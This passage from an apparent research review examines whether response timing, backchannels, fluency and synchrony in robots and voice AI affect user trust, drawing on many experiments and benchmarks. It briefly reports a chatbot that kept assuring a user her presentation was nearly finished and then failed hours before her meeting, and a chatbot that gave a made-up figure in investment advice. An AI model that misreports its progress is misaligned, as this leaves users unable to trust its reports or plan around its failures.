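Some delays do come from work that improves the answer. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) tested two versions of the language model Qwen3 on simulated medical consultations and varied how much they could reason at each turn. Accuracy rose with reasoning time up to a peak at about four seconds per reply. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model made better decisions about when to stop work with a little reasoning than in a fast mode, scoring 3.65 points higher on 128 cases. More reasoning also slowed replies, with 8.9% of answers taking longer than ten seconds at high effort, compared with 0.2% at low effort.

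Users who give slower answers credit for this extra work would be wrong to do so when software has only delayed the reply, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment. However, the two cases may look the same on screen. Whether designers should ever add such delays is partly an ethical question.

Even a delay that comes entirely from useful reasoning can mislead users, because models that adjust their effort spend longer on harder questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant answers easy questions at once and gets 95% of them right. It reasons for ten seconds about hard questions, which raises its accuracy on them from 55% to 70%. Its slow answers are still wrong more often than its quick ones, so a user who trusts the slow answers more is mistaken.

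The link between delay and reasoning may also weaken. *Don't Wait to Reply* proposes that a model start reasoning before the user's next message arrives. A quick reply could then involve as much reasoning as a slow one.

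## The view that a system's reliability matters more than its timing

If waiting time is a poor guide to the quality of an answer, users may learn to ignore it and judge a system by its results. A driver whose satnav sends her down a dead end three times in a week will probably stop relying on it, however promptly it gives directions. On this view, trust depends on performance, and timing mostly changes how pleasant a system is to use. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that delay made replies seem more thoughtful but did not measurably change how people used them.

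Sceptics can add that good timing is often a real benefit. If a robot hands over a part just as a worker reaches for it, they get more done together, and the worker is not wrong to value the robot for that.

### Meta-analyses of trust in robots

The usual evidence for this view is a meta-analysis by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They combined the results of 10 papers that reported correlations with trust and 11 that reported experiments. They separated a robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarm rate, from its other attributes, such as its personality and how human it looks. They also looked at the people involved and at the environment, meaning the task and the team.

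| Factor | Correlation with trust (r) | Effect in experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| People | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The second column gives differences in average trust in standard deviations, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large. Performance has the larger figure in both columns, but the difference is much less certain in the experiments, where the figure of 0.71 is based on only two studies. The figure for other attributes is based on eight, with a margin of error from 0.28 to 0.65. Even the correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust, and the correlation differed greatly from study to study.

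Neither column is about timing, which is a bigger problem for the sceptic. Hancock and colleagues searched for studies with terms such as "failure rate", "predictability" and "proximity", but not "response time" or "synchrony". They found that performance matters more than a mixed group of other features, but timing might matter more or less than that group. Nearly all the studies also measured trust with a single questionnaire after the interaction, so the results concern attitudes rather than reliance.

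Hancock's group updated the analysis ten years later in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the update again found that factors related to the robot affect trust more than those related to the person, but some personal factors now mattered too, including how satisfied people were with the interaction. Good timing could well improve satisfaction, and so might raise trust indirectly, even if reliability matters more.

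### A robot that fails on rusty screws

Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, varied a robot's reliability. Thirty-two people wore headsets that made a virtual robot arm appear in the room, and worked with it to take the screws out of five electric car batteries. The first battery had only normal screws, and each later one had more rusty ones. The robot removed every screw in one run, but in the other it failed on the rusty ones, and on the last battery it struck the casing and caused a virtual explosion. Everyone did both runs, and half started with the run in which the robot removed every screw.

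After the last battery, people rated their trust at 6.0 out of 7 on average when the robot was reliable and 2.69 when it was unreliable. The explosion explains much of that gap, but the averages were already about 5.8 and 4.4 after the fourth battery. Trust also fell about twice as fast as it rose.

These differences are much larger than any Tan and colleagues found between short and long delays, the biggest of which was about a third of a point on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough, since an explosion is more drastic than an 18-second wait. The unreliable robot also had timing problems, because it sometimes got stuck, which delayed the work and left a screw in place.

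The experiment also shows that trust depends on more than performance. In later runs, the robot announced "I can" or "I cannot" before attempting a rusty screw. When it failed on these screws but had correctly warned people beforehand, they rated their trust at 4.88, compared with 3.25 for the same people when it failed without a warning. The higher rating may have been reasonable, because a worker can plan around a failure she expects. However, Alhaji and colleagues required people to let the robot go ahead whatever it announced, so these runs cannot show how the warnings affect reliance.

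Evidence on behaviour is mixed. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes an experiment that Topoglu and colleagues published in July 2026, in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The men became less willing to accept Pepper's recommendations when it made errors, both when it nodded, gestured and said "uh-huh" and when it stood still. This fits the view that reliability matters more than timing. However, Pepper's errors included interruptions as well as poor suggestions, so bad turn-taking may have caused some of the drop.

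Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, report that Kahr and colleagues found people gave a more accurate AI higher trust ratings but did not change their behaviour towards it. If accuracy can change ratings without changing behaviour, then finding no behavioural effect in a study of timing is not evidence that timing has an unusually weak effect.

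### Measuring fluency

Researchers in robotics use the word "fluency" for how well the actions of a person and a robot fit together in time. Guy Hoffman, who works on human-robot collaboration, proposed four measures of it, each expressed as a share of the total time that a task takes:

- Human idle time is the time the person spends waiting.
- Robot idle time is the time the robot spends waiting.
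- Concurrent activity is the time when both are working.
- Functional delay is the sum of the gaps between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action. If the second action starts before the first has ended, the overlap counts as negative.

Suppose a robot fetches two parts, one at a time, and a person fits them. Fetching takes 4 seconds, fitting takes 6, and the person needs a second to take each part. If the robot waits for the person to finish the first part before fetching the second, it fetches from 0 to 4 seconds and from 12 to 16, and the person fits the parts from 5 to 11 and from 17 to 23. If the robot anticipates when the person will finish, it leaves for the second part at 7 seconds and returns at 11, just as the person finishes the first. The person fits the second part from 12 to 18.

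| | Robot waits | Robot anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 23 s | 18 s |
| Human idle time | 11 s (48%) | 6 s (33%) |
| Robot idle time | 15 s (65%) | 10 s (56%) |
| Concurrent activity | 0 s (0%) | 4 s (22%) |
| Functional delay | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 s (13%) | 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 s (−11%) |

The anticipating robot is better on all four measures, and on a longer job each additional part would take 7 seconds instead of 12. But none of the measures includes accuracy. If the waiting robot brings the wrong part one time in ten, the anticipating robot may do so just as often.

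### What fluency does for output and for trust

Real robots produce gains of this kind. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Collaboration Models for Fluent Operations in Industrial Tasks* (2017), 80 engineering students assembled products with a robot arm. Total assembly time and idle time were lower when the robot adapted its timing to the student than when it followed a fixed schedule or simply reacted to sensors. Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, likewise found that untrained people worked significantly more efficiently with a robot that anticipated their actions.

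Paliga (2023), in *The Relationships of Human-Cobot Interaction Fluency with Job Performance and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed 200 factory workers who operate cobots, robots designed to work right beside a person. Workers who described the work as more fluent also reported better performance and more satisfaction, though these links were weaker when their workload was high. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it cannot show which came first. It also cannot show that fluency raises trust, because Paliga counts operators' trust in the robot as part of fluency.

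In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on trust more directly. They filmed a person working with Sawyer, an industrial robot arm, and varied the timing between videos. About 50 people watched each set of three videos and rated eight statements, including "The robot was trustworthy".

None of the changes in timing detectably affected how trustworthy viewers rated the robot. In one set, functional delay went from 8% of the task time to −5%, and in another, concurrent activity went from 28% to 49%. Viewers agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently together when concurrent activity was higher. So they perceived better timing without finding the robot more trustworthy, as the sceptical view predicts. However, the evidence against an effect on trust was weak in some sets, and watching a robot on video involves no risk.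 People who depend on the robot for their own work might respond differently.

People who work with an anticipating robot do think better of it in other ways. MIT Media Lab's *Symon and The Factory* reports that people in an earlier experiment by Hoffman and Breazeal saw such a robot as more committed to the team. Similarly, Michael and colleagues' viewers expected the helper in the bucket chain to stay longer. In *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation*, people credited the anticipating robot with more human qualities, but blamed and belittled themselves more. Self-blame could lead to overreliance, because people who assume a mistake was theirs have less reason to check the robot. Neither experiment tested this.

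Fluency might also lead to overreliance by leaving the person less time to check the robot's work. In the invented example, the person waits 11 seconds with one robot and 6 with the other, and could use the extra 5 seconds to check the part. Suppose that one part in ten is wrong, and that the faster pace leads the person to miss one more of every 20 wrong parts. Over 200 parts, the faster robot then saves about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, but the person misses one more error. The fluent robot is the better choice unless that error takes more than 17 minutes to put right, which it might not in a toy factory but certainly could in an operating theatre.

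### A beep just before the robot acts

Experiments by Maehigashi and colleagues provide evidence that timing can affect trust in a robot when its performance stays the same. According to Tsumura and Yamada's summary, the timing of a robot's beeps significantly affected people's trust in one experiment, and beeps could have effects comparable to spoken signals of commitment or success. In another, a sound just before an action raised trust if the action was correct and lowered it if the action was incorrect.

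A strict version of the sceptical view, on which only performance matters, cannot explain this, because a beep does not make an action any more correct. But the direction of the beep's effect depended on what the robot did next, so it seems to have made people pay more attention to the robot's performance, good or bad. If so, it should help people match their trust to the robot's reliability, which is how Tsumura and Yamada describe the effect of the sounds.

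A designer could still misuse the effect. If a robot beeped before jobs it nearly always gets right and stayed silent before difficult ones, people would notice its successes more than its failures. They would then trust it more than its overall record warrants, even though every beep came at the right moment.

The experiments provide less evidence about responsive timing. Maehigashi and colleagues timed the beep to the robot's own action rather than to anything the person had just done, so they did not test latency, turn-taking, contingency or synchrony as they occur in conversation.

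### Following a robot after seeing it fail

The hardest result for the sceptic to explain comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 volunteers, one at a time, follow a robot to a meeting room. The robot led half of them straight there, but with the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled. Once the volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot, now outside the door, pointed towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked door the volunteer had come in through.

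All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. In further trials with 16 people, Robinette and colleagues made the robot's failures worse. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

If people's reliance depended on a system's record, at least some of the 13 should have ignored the robot. But with so small a sample, the true rate of following it could be as low as about 80%, so the failure could have had a modest effect that the experiment missed. Most of the volunteers were students, who may have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger. They had also seen only one failure, at a task that mattered little, while people in Alhaji and colleagues' experiment saw repeated failures.

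The setting also seems to matter. In the same group's earlier on-screen evacuation simulations, people tended not to trust a robot that had already made mistakes. A real alarm and real smoke leave little time to think, and people may have seen a robot with an official label as an authority. The view that people follow advice they have no chance to judge explains this result better than the sceptical view does.

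Robinette and colleagues did not vary the robot's timing, so their experiment is not evidence that smooth or prompt behaviour leads people to follow a faulty robot. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 52 studies, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) list the experiment under failures such as wrong actions, unresponsiveness and erratic behaviour, and cite a different study as their example of badly timed speech. The fire experiment does show that a visible failure may not reduce reliance. Something other than the robot's record kept people following it, which could have been timing, urgency, authority or faith in the experimenters.

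### Heavy use without trust

People also keep using chatbots that have failed them, and Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that overtrust is the wrong explanation. They studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used a chatbot every day. Between April and July 2025, the participants recorded examples of their use and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Google, which makes one of the chatbots the participants used, funded the research.

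Most participants said AI had made them more capable of shaping their own lives, which Beacock and colleagues call a gain in agency. These gains seemed to outweigh the AI's errors. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly done. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

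Some participants denied trusting AI at all. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A salesman said he accepted a small chance of error if the consequences were minor. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people like these are weighing what the chatbot does for them against the harm its mistakes might cause, rather than deciding whether to trust it.

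This is a fair objection to treating frequent use as a sign of overtrust. The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* shows that people can sensibly rely on a tool they know is sometimes wrong.

But the interviews do not rule out overtrust. The medical student did not notice the false figure until well into the conversation, so he relied on it for a while, despite what he said about trust. A German lawyer in the study said that chatbots present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct. Users who can't tell don't know how many errors they have missed, so they can't properly judge how much harm errors do. The researchers also recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error.

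Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in agency may be partly an illusion. The business owner felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. If she overestimated the gain, she expects more help from the system than it gives, which is a form of overtrust under Lee and See's definition of trust. This overtrust concerns the chatbot's value to her life, not the accuracy of its answers, but it could still keep her relying on it.

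Beacock and colleagues say that interviews cannot establish causes, and they call for surveys, experiments and analysis of conversation logs. The simplest way to tell the two explanations apart would be to ask heavy users how often their chatbot is wrong on particular kinds of question, and compare their answers with its actual error rate. Suppose two people use the same chatbot every day, and it is wrong 10% of the time. If one estimates 10% and the other 2%, only the second overtrusts it, even though their usage looks identical.

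Researchers could then tell both people the system's true reliability. If the second person relied on the system because she overtrusted it, she should start checking more answers, while the first already knew the figure and should carry on as before. Researchers could also raise the stakes, because someone who weighs the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake should check more when a mistake would do more harm.

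The test could also cover timing if the chatbot's speed were changed. Both people would have a good reason to use a faster chatbot more, because it saves time. But if their estimates of its accuracy also rose while its actual accuracy stayed the same, the speed would have caused overtrust.

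## Whether good timing shows that a machine has understood

A user who rates a chatbot as more accurate because it has become faster is mistaken only if its speed carries no information about its answers. When a person gives a quick, fitting reply, the speed does carry some information about the answer. Whether this is also true of a voice model depends on how the model decides when to speak.

### How a voice model decides when to speak

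Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that older voice assistants relied on a turn detector, a tiny model that guessed whether the user had finished speaking. The language model started work only after the detector had detected the end of the user's turn, so the timing of the reply could not reflect anything the language model had understood.

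A full-duplex model needs no separate detector, because it makes the decision itself many times a second. Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*, describe the steps in Diffuplex, a model from the chip company NVIDIA:

1. The model divides the incoming sound into chunks of 80 milliseconds.
2. After each chunk it chooses to keep listening, take the floor, keep speaking or yield the floor. The choice depends on the sound so far and on its own earlier choices.
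3. When it takes the floor, another process starts to write the reply. This process drafts a block of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at once and revises the whole block repeatedly.
4. After a few revisions, the model fixes the first eight tokens and sends them to a speech synthesiser, while it goes on revising the rest.
5. If the model yields the floor, it cuts off whatever speech remains.

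During a three-second question, the model chooses about 37 times whether to keep listening or start speaking, and it should nearly always keep listening. The user hears the opening words before the model has settled the rest of its answer. A quick start therefore shows that the model classified the turn as finished, but not that it had worked out what to say. Still, timing and answering use most of the same parameters, so the timing can draw on what the model has learned about language.

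The separation goes further in OpenAI's GPT-Live, which uses one model for the voice and another for the thinking. Uberti and Malkani write that a slow search can delay its own result without interrupting the flow of speech. Developers can also choose the model that does the thinking. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests a model called Luna for routine bookings and the more capable Astra for complex complaints, with the same voice model in front of both. Two companies' phone lines could therefore pause and say "mhmm" in the same way even though the model behind one reasons much better than the model behind the other. A caller might still learn something from a long wait for a researched answer, since the voice model can fill the gap only briefly.

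### A small network for "uh-huh"

Diffuplex's four choices do not include a backchannel. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) built a component that only times backchannels, so researchers can see exactly what triggers one. They added it to two full-duplex models, the larger being the seven-billion-parameter PersonaPlex.

At each step, the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the conversation so far. The added network turns this list into the probability that a backchannel should begin at the next step:

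p_t = σ(W₂ · GELU(W₁h_t + b₁) + b₂)

h_t is the hidden state at step t, and the network learns the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ in training. It first forms many weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. GELU leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The network then combines the results into a single score, and σ converts it into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

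Züfle and colleagues trained the network on about 2,000 hours of English conversation. Backchannels begin in about 1% of steps, so a network that never predicted one would be right 99% of the time. To keep it from learning to do that, the researchers weighted the steps where a backchannel began nine times as heavily as the others. They also ignored every step at which the model's side was speaking or both sides were silent.

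When the model is in use, the software triggers a backchannel whenever p_t is at or above a threshold, τ. It inserts a special token into the model's output, and the model then generates the wording, such as "yeah" or "right". If p_t is 0.6, the user hears a backchannel when the threshold is 0.5 and silence when it is 0.7, even though the model has understood the user equally well in both cases.

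The lowest threshold made PersonaPlex sound most attentive, but it also made the model interrupt most. Züfle and colleagues tried several settings on Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests that *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) also uses and describes. From the highest threshold to the lowest, PersonaPlex went from about 5 backchannels a minute to about 16, and from starting to talk in 62% of the cases where a recorded speaker had only paused to 77%.

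To test the placement, the researchers took 35 clips of 10 to 20 seconds from conversations between people, each with one backchannel. They made three versions of each clip, with the backchannel where the person had put it, where PersonaPlex put it, or at a random point. Four listeners rated how appropriate each version sounded. PersonaPlex's placement scored 4.37 out of 5, the person's 4.34 and random placement 3.77.

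The difference between PersonaPlex and the people could easily be due to chance, so raters could hardly use placement to tell them apart. The random version did significantly worse, but its score of 3.77 is still fairly good, which suggests that a misplaced "uh-huh" doesn't sound very wrong. The raters were judging other people's conversations, and nobody asked them whether the listener in the clip had understood anything.

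### Whether the timing depends on the words

These backchannels have some connection to what the speaker says, because the network's only input is the hidden state, which the model computes partly from the speaker's words. Züfle and colleagues played the models 12 recorded conversations with the backchannels silenced, and trained a separate small network to predict from the hidden states when people had given backchannels. Its predictions were much more accurate for PersonaPlex after the backchannel training than before. The hidden states therefore contain some of the information that people use to time a backchannel.

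*Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Riera, Brusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for turns. The researchers had two copies of Moshi, an earlier full-duplex model, talk to each other about booking a medical appointment. They could predict from one copy's internal states when either copy was about to pause or hand over the turn. The predictions got worse when the researchers added noise to the sound passing between the copies, so the predictions depended partly on the partner's speech arriving clearly.

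However, the predictions were better than chance even when they used states almost two seconds old. Riera and colleagues suspect that the results look better than they should. Every conversation began from the same prompt, so the predictor may have learned the usual rhythm of such calls.

Neither experiment shows that the meaning of the words matters. A hidden state can also encode pitch, loudness and pauses, and the Rapport Agent timed its nods from features like these without processing meaning. Noise garbles the melody of speech as well as the words, so a better test would play the model speech with normal melody but scrambled words. If its backchannels still came in the same places, their timing would not be evidence of comprehension. Worse placement would suggest some comprehension, though knowing where an "uh-huh" fits takes much less understanding than answering a question.

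### Good timing and what follows it

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) scored the timing of a model's action separately from what the model did next. They tested 14 full-duplex models on 4,691 cases, just over half of them from real recordings. Each case called for one of eight actions, such as waiting, taking a turn, giving a backchannel or interrupting someone who was about to do something dangerous.

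Fixed rules determined whether the timing was right. If a request was predictable except for a final detail, such as a date, the model had to start its reply within half a second. If the user's last words changed the request, it had three seconds. When the timing was right, the language model GPT-5.4 usually judged the follow-through, such as whether the reply met all of the user's requirements.

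Some of the most striking results come from live tests in which the user reacted while the model was speaking. A quick "Yeah. Yeah." can mean that the user has understood, so the model should keep talking but finish soon. A doubtful "Hmm?" calls for a simpler explanation. Ten of the models could take part in these tests.

| What the user's reaction called for | Model kept talking | Follow-through, where it kept talking |
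|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as before | 90.5% | 73.3% |
| A shorter answer | 85.4% | 4.5% |
| A simpler answer | 88.9% | 5.7% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that models can recognise when to keep talking but often fail to understand why the user spoke. This may overstate what the models recognise, because a model that ignored the user would also keep talking and pass the timing test. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that cannot listen while it speaks, and a user's "ok" or "mhm" did not disrupt it in any of 30 attempts. The models in DuplexAct did well when they should carry on and badly when they should adapt, which would be expected if they mostly ignored such reactions.

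The benchmark itself may have caused some of the failures. Even people did not always find the reactions clear. When annotators checked a sample, about 80% of their individual judgements supported the label "shorten" and 76% the label "simplify". GPT-5.4 also had instructions to count ambiguous cases as failures. But neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a failure rate of about 95%.

A model can also pass a timing test just by talking a lot. In cases that called for an interruption, Moshi broke in early enough 67.5% of the time, but it never gave the help or warning that the user needed. On average, it started about four seconds before the point when the researchers thought an interruption was due.

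The pattern was different when the models took an ordinary turn. The four commercial models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba, started on time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of cases, but followed through in 79% to 83% of those. The open model Raon-SpeechChat had the best timing, at 65.2%, but followed through in only 23%. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only about 0.17, where 1 would mean that both scores rank the models in the same order. With so few models, the true relationship could be considerably stronger or even negative.

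The commercial models gave the expected backchannel in less than 4% of cases. But they usually followed through when they took a turn, so their silence was poor evidence that they had not understood.

### The comparison DuplexAct leaves out

Dong and colleagues scored follow-through only when the timing was right, so these scores do not show whether good timing predicts understanding. To judge how much a well-timed reply should raise a user's confidence, we also need to know how often replies are good when the timing is bad.

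Take two invented assistants that each answer 100 requests:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-timed replies | 40 | 40 |
| Good answers among them | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Badly timed replies | 60 | 60 |
| Good answers among them | 48 (80%) | 24 (40%) |

A and B would both score 40% for timing and 80% for follow-through in DuplexAct. A's timing is unrelated to the quality of its answers, but B's well-timed replies are twice as likely to be good as its badly timed ones, so a user would be right to trust the well-timed ones more.

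Researchers could find out which assistant real models resemble by having the same judge score the badly timed replies. This would work for ordinary turns but not for every action. For example, a model that falls silent when it should have kept talking leaves no continuation to judge.

### Comparing one system with another

In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers assessed answers regardless of timing. They played the same recorded speech to six full-duplex systems and to a cascade, a chain of separate programs that transcribe speech, write an answer and read it aloud. The cascade treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn. The last column of the table gives the share of questions in long conversations that each system answered consistently with what had come before.

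| System | Waited through pauses | Gave backchannels | Logic questions right, of 10 | Kept track of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77% | 60% | 10 | 85% |
| Gemini Live | 46% | 50% | 10 | 88% |
| GPT-Realtime | 87% | 10% | 10 | 67% |
| PersonaPlex | 75% | 83% | 3 | 30% |
| Freeze-Omni | 50% | 0% | 4 | 35% |
| Moshi | 29% | 78% | 3 | 14% |
| Cascade | 0% | 5% | 10 | 75% |

Among the six full-duplex systems, those with better timing overall also did better on spoken tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. So a user who chose among these six by timing would have tended to pick a more capable one. Adding the cascade lowers the correlation to 0.36, because the cascade had the best score on spoken tasks and nearly the worst timing.

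The correlation of 0.83 mostly reflects a gap between three commercial systems and three open ones. The commercial systems scored about the same on spoken tasks (34 to 36 out of 50), although their timing scores ranged from 70% to 86%. Some of the spoken tasks also required the system to speak or stay silent at the right moment, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. A correlation between systems also does not show that one system's well-timed replies are better than its badly timed ones, which is what someone using a single assistant needs to know.

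Backchannels were a worse sign of understanding than timing overall. PersonaPlex and Moshi gave them most reliably but were the worst at keeping track of the conversation. GPT-Live kept track well, and OpenAI presents its "mhmm" as a sign that it is following along, but Gemini Live kept track slightly better while giving fewer backchannels.

Gemini Live's rate is also far higher than in DuplexAct, where the same Google model gave the expected backchannel in 1% of cases. DuplexAct tested for a signal with a particular meaning, either agreement or doubt, in a short clip, while InteractionBench counted any brief acknowledgement during a long turn, as long as the system did not take over.

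Other recent models show that a system can answer well and still interrupt. *D2* (2026) reports a model that replied about half a second after the user finished and scored 4.56 out of 5 for its answers after an interruption. But it stayed silent through only 21.3% of the user's mid-turn pauses. BayLing-Duplex stayed silent through 72.2% and scored 3.55 for its answers. A user who took interruptions as a sign of poor understanding would have preferred BayLing-Duplex, despite its lower answer score.

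Counselling is a harder test, because a reply can sound caring while overlooking the person's underlying problem. Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026), in *CounselPlex*, give the example of someone who mentions a recent trauma and, eight turns later, describes feeling "constantly on edge". A version of PersonaPlex trained on counselling conversations replied with sympathy and mindfulness techniques but did not mention the trauma. The researchers' own model, CounselPlex, connected the feeling to the trauma. It stores a short phrase for the underlying problem and feeds that phrase back into itself while the person speaks.

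CounselPlex also scored higher than the original PersonaPlex for the quality of its replies (2.69 against 2.28 out of 5, as judged by GPT-4.1). But it took about a second to reply, compared with 0.07 seconds for PersonaPlex, and gave no backchannels (listening noises) on Full-Duplex-Bench. Anyone who judged the two by quick replies and backchannels would have chosen the model with the lower quality score. How often they spoke during pauses would have been a better guide, since CounselPlex spoke during 7% of artificial pauses and PersonaPlex during 58%. However, part of CounselPlex's lead in quality came from answering more often, and the two scored about the same on the turns that every model answered.

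### Patience that came from the network

He and colleagues also found that timing can depend on factors outside the model, such as connection delay. Measured where a user would hear it, GPT-Live had the best timing of the seven systems, passing 86% of the tests. When the researchers used its server's own clock to remove a connection delay of about 1.5 seconds, the score fell to 56%.

By the server's clock, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of 30 pauses, but a user would have heard it wait through 23 of them. In 21 of 30 ordinary turns, it began answering 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user had finished. The connection delayed the speech enough that the model seemed to have waited. With a faster connection, the same model would interrupt more often, even though its understanding would be the same.

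The size of this effect may be specific to this test. He and colleagues reached GPT-Live through a proxy, an intermediate server that adds delay, and had to reconstruct part of its timeline afterwards. They also instructed the commercial systems to correct grammar on request, which may have made GPT-Live more likely to speak. It sometimes gave unrequested advice during pauses, such as "You don't need a comma".

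The results may be quite different in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that the language-learning company Speak saw almost 80% fewer interruptions with GPT-Live-1 than with earlier turn-based systems. He and colleagues tested GPT-Live-1 but not its successor, GPT-Live-1.1. They could not check Gemini Live or GPT-Realtime for the same effect because those servers do not report their own times.

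## Whether moving in synchrony with a machine raises trust in it

A machine's timing can mislead people only if they respond to it. The largest body of experiments on whether people respond to timing concerns synchrony, such as marching, dancing or praying in unison. Many of these experiments suggest that people like, trust and help strangers more after moving in time with them. If that is true and also holds for machines, a robot could gain trust by nodding in time with its user, which is much easier to build than the ability to give good advice.

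### A walk across campus

Wiltermuth and Heath's 2009 experiments are among the most cited in this field. *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (Atwood, Schachner and Mehr, 2022) describes the first, in which groups of three volunteers walked around a campus with an experimenter for seven minutes. Some groups were told to walk in step, and the others walked normally. Those who walked in step felt more connected to one another, more similar, more trusting and more like a team, but no happier.

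The volunteers learned almost nothing from the walk about whether the others deserved their trust, so the effect, if it is real, could produce overtrust.

In *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony*, Rennung and Göritz (2016) converted the results of all three experiments to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The effect was 1.14 in the first experiment (30 people), which is very large, 0.83 in the second (96 people), and 0.53 in the third (105 people). The effects shrank as the samples grew, but sample size may not be the reason, because the later experiments also used music and smaller movements.

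Researchers have three main explanations for such effects, each with different implications for machines. One is that synchrony makes people distinguish less sharply between themselves and others. People recognise their own actions partly because what they see and feel matches what they expected. When someone claps in time with a partner, she sees the partner's hands meet just when she expects her own to. This makes the two harder to tell apart, and she starts to treat the partner with some of the favour she shows herself. Rennung and Göritz compare this to the rubber-hand illusion, in which a fake hand comes to feel like one's own. Since a rubber hand has no mind, this explanation suggests that a robot might produce the effect as well as a person does.

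Another explanation depends on shared intention. *Let's Dance Together* proposes that when people set out to keep time together, succeeding immediately shows them that they can cooperate, and each then expects more cooperation from the others. For this to work with a robot, the user would presumably have to think that the robot was also trying to keep time with them.

The last explanation is reward. Rennung and Göritz describe a brain-imaging experiment by Kokal and colleagues in which drumming in synchrony activated the caudate, a region involved in reward, and people with more activation later gave their fellow drummer more help. People may come to associate the pleasure of success with the partner who was there at the time, whether human or machine. But this experiment had only 18 participants.

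In all three explanations, people come to trust a partner without learning whether the partner is right about anything. *Beyond unison* (Romero-Naranjo, 2026) suggests that trust could have a better basis when musicians play different parts, because each can hear who holds their part after a neighbour loses the beat, and can later choose to cooperate with whoever proved reliable. If synchrony only blurred the line between self and others, they should favour all their fellow players equally. Nobody has yet tested whether they favour the reliable ones. Even if Romero-Naranjo is right, holding a beat through a disturbance shows only that a robot can keep time.

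### Sixty experiments, and what the experimenters knew

Rennung and Göritz combined 60 experiments from 1988 to 2015. Half of them had 48 participants or fewer. The average effect of synchrony was 0.48, so a typical person in a synchrony group scored higher than about 68% of people in a comparison group. The effect was about the same for attitudes such as liking, closeness and trust (0.49) as for behaviour such as cooperation and helping (0.45).

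The results behind these averages differ greatly between experiments in which the experimenter knew which group a participant was in and those in which the experimenter did not know or was not present. An experimenter who knows may unintentionally be a little warmer towards the synchrony group.

| | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter knew the group | 0.60 (27 experiments) | 0.63 (17) |
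| Unclear | 0.29 (10) | 0.44 (9) |
| Experimenter did not know | 0.31 (11) | 0.07 (9) |

When experimenters were unaware, synchrony still affected attitudes, but only about half as much. The effect on behaviour was close to zero, but with only nine experiments the margin of error runs from −0.19 to 0.33, so a modest effect is still possible.

Experimenter awareness was not randomly assigned across the 60 experiments, so other differences between them could explain the gap. One possibility is the type of synchrony. In 17 of the experiments, people received the same touch at the same time as someone else, such as a brush stroke on the cheek, instead of moving together. None of those 17 clearly had an unaware experimenter. But leaving them out widens the gap, with an average effect on attitudes of about 0.7 in the remaining experiments with aware experimenters.

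Another possible problem is that Schachner and Mehr, who later wrote the critique with Atwood, ran three of the nine experiments on behaviour with unaware experimenters, and all three found almost no effect. The average effect in the other six is still only about 0.15, so the weak result does not depend on the critics' own data.

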